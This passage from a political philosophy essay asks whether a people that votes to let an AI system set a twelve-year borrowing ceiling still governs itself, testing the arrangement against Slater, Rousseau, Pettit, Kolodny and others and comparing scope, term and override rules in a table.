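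The two uses of the analogy can conflict within a single country. A parliament tired of arguing about borrowing may be strongly tempted to hand the decisions to an AI system, and each year that this worked well would make it easier to hand over another subject. Citizens who foresaw this might want to entrench a rule about delegation itself, such as a ban on giving an AI system any power that an ordinary majority could not take back. That ban would rule out the borrowing ceiling as the referendum designed it, but parliament could still use the system to find hidden debts, or to calculate a ceiling that members could change by an ordinary vote.

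## Would the bound people still be governing itself?

Anyone who wants to ban a people from giving an AI a power that an ordinary majority can't take back has to explain what the people lose if they give it freely. Suppose the borrowing ceiling is a true case of self-binding. Every voter votes for it because she expects that she will later want to borrow too much, nobody dies or comes of age during the twelve years, and the AI system reads its mandate exactly as the voters meant it. In the ninth year most of them want to borrow for the railway, and the ceiling stops them. Does their earlier consent mean that they are still governing themselves?

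### The people as author

One reason to say yes is that a people governs itself when it lives under rules it made. Similarly, a novelist who publishes in instalments is still the author of her book, even though she can't rewrite the first chapter when she reaches the ninth.

But the referendum settled only who would write the ninth chapter. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, asks what such a choice is worth by imagining Landru, an AI that designs legislation using data about what the whole population wants. Politicians start copying Landru's proposals because these are so much better than their own. Eventually a politician departs from its advice, with bad results, and the outraged citizens vote in a referendum to let Landru make all policy from then on.

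Slater stipulates that Landru's laws are good and that fully informed citizens would have chosen them. He thinks the society has still lost part of its autonomy, because it no longer authorizes the decisions. He compares Landru to an assistant who orders new furniture without being asked. Her employer can complain even if he would later have asked her to do it. If he had told her to decide such things for him, he would have no complaint, but he might still feel that something was missing because he hadn't made the decisions himself. The AI system that sets the ceiling is like the assistant who was told to decide.

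Slater counts electing representatives as a form of authorization and doesn't think citizens must vote on everything. But he thinks authorization must be regular, because autonomy is a feature of a whole life or history rather than one moment in it. He considers a vote every fifty years on whether to keep Landru. He doesn't say how often would be enough, but he thinks the public needs more than an occasional say. Authorization must also be informed, so at least some people have to understand why the AI prefers one policy to another and be able to explain it to the rest.

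One vote in twelve years is not very regular, but the system decides only one subject and could publish reasons that auditors can test. Slater says autonomy comes in degrees and requires enough decisions of enough importance, and this people still decides about taxes, schools and war. His account therefore implies, with reservations, that the people would still be governing itself under the ceiling. The case would be stronger if voters reconfirmed the system at every general election.

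His account has a gap, though. If voters can authorize a party for four years without knowing what it will decide, he needs to explain why they can't authorize Landru for four years on the same terms. Kis used a similar argument against Waldron, and his answer was that voters can vote the party out.

### Voting for a dictator

A people can also choose its own subjection. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. We usually leave people's choices alone because a free choice is evidence that the person finds the result desirable, or at least bearable. A slave can't leave, so his staying is no evidence that he finds slavery bearable. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom can't require that someone be "free not to be free".

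Mill was writing about a person who sells himself into slavery and so gives up all his later freedom in a single act. He accepted that ordinary life constantly requires people to agree to particular limits on their freedom, and a twelve-year limit on borrowing is closer to those. But his point about evidence still applies, because a third of parliament can keep the rule in force, so it may last into its ninth year when the people no longer want it.

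Waldron makes the same objection about a whole people, in a passage that González-Ricoy quotes. If a people voted to try dictatorship, democrats might have a reason to allow it, but "it would not follow that dictatorship is democratic". Waldron distinguishes popular sovereignty, the principle that a people may choose its form of government, from democracy, which is one of the forms it might choose. A referendum shows that the people exercised popular sovereignty, but whether it now has a democracy depends on what it chose.

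González-Ricoy replies that this is true of some rules and false of others. He compares two provisions of Japan's 1947 constitution, which the Allies largely imposed. One guarantees the vote regardless of race, sex or property, and we call it democratic despite its origin. The other, a ban on forced marriage, is obviously a good rule, but he thinks it would be false to call it democratic, because the Japanese people did not adopt it. Italy's ban on nuclear energy is neither democratic nor undemocratic in its content, so people who call it democratic must mean that Italians voted for it in the referendums of 1987 and 2011. Their claim then depends on matters such as turnout and the quality of the debate.

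So on his account, rules about who governs and how, including many that Holmes called enabling, are democratic or not because of their content. Rules about other matters are democratic mainly because of how people adopted them. He supports this with the debate over a 2002 Spanish law that allowed courts to ban parties linked to terrorism. In 2003 the Supreme Court banned Batasuna, a Basque separatist party with roughly 200,000 voters. Parliament had passed the law by a large majority, but neither side thought this settled whether it was democratic. They argued about whether it disenfranchised citizens or protected democracy from its enemies.

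The borrowing ceiling contains rules of both kinds. If the referendum had only set a fixed limit of 3 per cent of national income, the ceiling would resemble the Italian ban, and a well-informed vote would make it democratic. But the referendum also moved a yearly decision from parliament to an AI system and raised the number of votes needed to take it back. Those are rules about who governs, like the Spanish law, so the referendum can't make them democratic. Even a fixed limit is partly political if repealing it takes two-thirds of parliament. González-Ricoy's reply therefore works better for the content of an entrenched rule than for its entrenchment.

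He also meant it as only a partial defence. In his dissertation, *Constitutionalism, the Workplace, and the Scope of Democracy*, he concludes that precommitment theories fail to give constitutional limits a democratic justification, because they don't deal adequately with disagreement.

### What Rousseau would let a people delegate

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau argues that a sovereign people can say it now wants what a certain man wants, but not that it will also want whatever he wants tomorrow. A people that simply promises to obey dissolves itself by that promise, because once it has a master it is no longer sovereign. By this reasoning, the voters could want a ceiling of 3 per cent on referendum day, but they were mistaken to think they could already want whatever figure the system would produce in the ninth year.

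Rousseau still allowed some delegation, because he distinguished the sovereign, which makes general laws, from the government, which applies them. The people can give officials the job of governing and take it back whenever they like. He wanted the people to assemble at fixed times and vote separately on whether to keep the present form of government and whether to leave it in the hands of those now running it. Nobody could keep either question off the agenda. For the ceiling, citizens would vote on whether an AI system should set it at all, and then on whether this system should.

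He also thought that the people's silence could count as consent to their rulers' commands, provided they were free to object. His verdict on the ceiling therefore depends almost entirely on the override. If a majority could end the arrangement whenever it wished, the system would have the role of an official, and leaving it alone for twelve years would count as consent. But when 101 members can keep the arrangement in place, the people's silence doesn't show that they consent to it.

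Rousseau suggested that the more important a decision is, the closer the vote should be to unanimity, and that urgent decisions should need a margin of only one vote. The ceiling does the reverse, since it requires only a modest majority for the important change and a large one for urgent borrowing.

Taken literally, his claim about the will would mean that ordinary promises take away our freedom. Someone who promises in March to look after a neighbour's child in June is still free, even if she would rather go to the beach when the day comes. But her promise is to the neighbour, whereas a people that has promised only itself can release itself, as Hobbes saw. If it has promised its lenders, it may owe it to them to keep the ceiling, but meeting that obligation is not a way of governing itself.

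### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose kind master never interferes with him is still unfree, because he can do as he likes only as long as the master lets him. Pettit calls this domination, which means living under somebody's uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not they use it. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that a state that aims to prevent domination must protect citizens from being dominated by one another and must also avoid dominating them itself. The borrowing ceiling mostly concerns the second task.

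A state avoids dominating its citizens if they control it on equal terms. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, set out Pettit's conditions for this. Citizens need equal votes in competitive elections, and individuals and groups must be able to contest particular decisions, so that they aren't simply at the mercy of the majority. Officials must also decide on grounds that everyone can accept as relevant. When these conditions hold, someone who loses can put the result down to "tough luck" rather than suspect that a hostile or privileged group is behind it.

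Sparks and Jayaram argue that automation should appeal to anyone who holds this view. A police officer who may search people on "reasonable suspicion" has some power over everyone she meets, however good her intentions. An automated system has no will of its own, so on Pettit's definition it can't dominate anyone. It doesn't reward deference or act on moods, and people can learn in advance what it will do.

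Their argument is strongest where officials decide thousands of individual cases, because a citizen then has reason to fear that this officer will treat him worse than the last one did. A borrowing ceiling is set once a year for the whole country, so it involves much less of that discretion to remove. They also assume that the system has no discretion, which is true of a formula but not of a language model that has to interpret its mandate.

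In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Robert Sparrow uses the same theory to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that people living under a superintelligent AI, which could interfere in their choices without regard to their interests, would be unfree however well it treated them, since "the pets of kind owners are still pets." The system that sets the ceiling is far less powerful, because it only produces a number and treasury officials do everything else. Sparrow's argument would start to apply if the system could block payments itself and nobody could stop it.

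Pettit wants checks that stop majorities from doing whatever they like, so on his account the high threshold for overriding the ceiling isn't a flaw in itself. But citizens have no other way to contest the ceiling. A town that loses its railway can't appeal to anyone, and a country divided over the railway has no agreed grounds on which the system could decide against it. This is close to Tucker's objection to unelected officials making large choices about who gains and who loses. Bertsou and colleagues add, in a chapter of *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, that using AI can make public decisions harder to question. The ceiling, as set up in the referendum, therefore fails Pettit's test. It would come much closer to passing if any citizen could challenge a ceiling before an independent panel, and if the mandate listed the considerations the system may take into account.

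### Equal because nobody has a say

In *Rule Over None II*, Niko Kolodny (2014) argues that democracy matters because it helps people live together as equals, with nobody above or below anybody else. This requires that no citizen have more opportunity than another to influence political decisions. He rejects the views that democracy is valuable because it is a form of self-government or because it gives people what they want.

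A procedure can meet this requirement by giving everyone the same influence or by giving nobody any. When a state drafts soldiers by lottery, no citizen has more say than another over who goes. Sparks and Jayaram note that Kolodny also writes favourably of inherited laws, which he calls rule by the "dead hand of the past". The dead don't live among us, so they can't be our social superiors. An AI system doesn't live among us either, so Sparks and Jayaram conclude that people who share Kolodny's concern should welcome it.

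In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", an AI that rules by its own judgment about justice and the common good and isn't bound by what people prefer. Unlike a dictator, the algocrat wouldn't live in the society it rules or collect privileges there, so Lechterman doubts that the argument from social equality can rule it out.

Equal powerlessness satisfies Kolodny's account if the people are subject to a machine that really is nobody's instrument and has no standing in society. The subjects of an absolute king are also equally powerless, and nobody would call them equals in the relevant sense, but for Kolodny the problem there is the king, who stands above everyone else. If such a machine replaces the king, the subjects have no superior left to complain about. This doesn't count against Kolodny's account, because he never offered it as an account of self-government.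 But his argument can show at most that none of the people living under the ceiling rules the others, which is not enough to show that they govern themselves.

### The people behind the system

In practice, somebody writes the mandate, trains the model and can replace it. When an update lowers the ceiling by 0.4 per cent of national income, the engineers who made the update have had more influence over the budget than millions of voters. Kolodny objects to this kind of unequal influence, whether or not the engineers meant any harm.

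Sparks and Jayaram consider the objection that automated systems are only tools of the people who design them. They answer that it is better to live under a designer's general decisions, made beforehand, than under an official's decision about your own case. They admit that Pettit would want more, and suggest that elected representatives should introduce the system, that citizens should be able to contest its decisions, and that those decisions should depend only on factors everyone can accept. Their first answer gives less support to the borrowing ceiling, again because a designer's general decision is nearly the same as the decision in this year's case.

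In *Replies*, Kolodny discusses impersonal frameworks that leave some people inferior to others. These remarks point to two possible remedies. One is to give people equal influence over the framework, and the other is to change it so that it gives nobody more power than anyone else. Applied to the ceiling, the first would require parliament, or an assembly chosen by lot, to approve every change to the system. The second could mean freezing the model on referendum day so that nobody could change it for twelve years.

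Kolodny's argument gives no clear reason to choose between freezing the model and requiring democratic approval of every change, but the other accounts all favor democratic approval. A frozen model is the worst case for Rousseau, who wanted the people to be able to dismiss its officials at any time, and for Pettit it would put the system beyond everybody's control. Control over the designers can change Kolodny's answer from no to yes, but it meets only part of what Rousseau and Pettit ask for, because the people might control every update and still be unable to lift the ceiling.

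Even a neutral system might fail to treat people as equals. In *Dehumanising Borders*, Branford objects to using AI in border controls on grounds of equality, even though the AI would be meant to make those controls less unequal.

### What people might miss

Some writers on AI rule think that Pettit's and Kolodny's standards were designed for human rulers and don't apply well to machines. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) says this about standards of legitimacy in general, and concludes that critics of rule by algorithm need new grounds for their objection. Those who value democracy only for its results need them most. Lechterman points out that if an AI governed better, they would have to consider handing over power a moral obligation. The idea has some public support. In a 2021 survey he cites, 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, though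 only 31 per cent of British respondents did.

Lechterman reports that some philosophers value democracy because it lets people see their social world as something they made. On this view, people could reasonably feel alienated from a world run by an AI, even if the AI served their interests. Lechterman isn't sure how heavily this concern should weigh against a large reduction in injustice. The concern is weaker for the borrowing ceiling, which the voters made, than for the algocrat.

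Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that rule by whoever is most likely to be right gives a people too little opportunity to build a record of moral achievement together. If a country could borrow for its own comfort but decides, after a hard argument, to leave its children less debt, it has done something to be proud of. Under the ceiling, it would leave them the same debt but would only have complied with a rule. Supporters could fairly answer that the voters deserve credit for adopting the ceiling, as Ulysses does for having himself tied up. But they earned that credit in a single day, and by the ninth year much of it would belong to people who had left office or lost interest.

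Sparks and Jayaram are sympathetic to automation, but think it might remove a useful kind of blame. If a judge is careless, the people she judges can resent her in return, and she knows it. We can criticise an automated system, but resenting it makes no sense unless it has something like a will. If the ceiling forces a hospital to close, the finance minister can say that the system set the figure, the supplier can say that the voters approved the mandate, and both may be telling the truth. Sparks and Jayaram aren't certain how much losing this kind of blame matters, and remark that society isn't like a marriage. Elections work partly by letting angry people punish someone, so the loss probably matters more for a budget than for a speeding ticket.

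### Changing the scope, the term and the override

Someone who thinks authorship is enough will accept any version of the ceiling that the people voted for, even a permanent one that covers everything, which is why Mill and Waldron reject that view. Under the other accounts, the answer changes at different points. The table shows what each account seems to imply. In Rousseau's column, parliament's decision counts as the people's, although he would have wanted the citizens to vote themselves.

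| Arrangement | Slater | Rousseau | Pettit | Kolodny, if no citizen can steer the system | Kolodny, if its supplier can |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament chooses the acceptable risk each year and the system calculates the ceiling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if others can check the sums |
| The system sets the ceiling and an ordinary majority can lift it at once | Yes, if it explains itself | Yes | Yes, if citizens can also appeal | Yes | Doubtful |
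| The referendum's design, with twelve years and two-thirds votes in two sessions | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |
| The same terms for the whole budget | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| All policy, for ever, with no override | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Scope matters most to Slater. If the system decided only how much local councils could borrow for street lighting, even a twelve-year term would leave the people with nearly all the power it had before. If it decided the whole budget, citizens would still vote in elections but would have few important decisions left to authorize. Rousseau's objection applies even to the street lighting case, because a people that can't take back that power has a master, though only in a very small matter.

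For Rousseau, the answer depends on the override. It would for Kis too, because he requires that the people be able to reverse or dismiss its delegate. Pettit could tolerate a fairly high threshold if citizens had other ways to contest the ceiling. Kolodny has less to say about thresholds, since under a two-thirds rule each member still has one vote and might one day be on the side the rule favours. He would have more reason to object if the same party always wanted low borrowing, because the rule would then regularly let its members prevail over a larger number of their fellow citizens.

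The accounts differ most sharply on how the passage of time affects the arrangement. Slater wants citizens to renew their authorization regularly, so for him it gets worse with every year that passes without a vote. Rousseau would object to even one year if the people couldn't end it sooner. But Kolodny's complaint can fade as the ceiling gets older, if we drop the assumption that nobody dies. In the first year, the people who wrote the mandate are alive and have had unusual influence over their fellow citizens. After eighty years they are all dead, and provided nobody living can steer the system, no one is left to be anyone's superior. Jefferson thought such a law would have lost its authority long before then.
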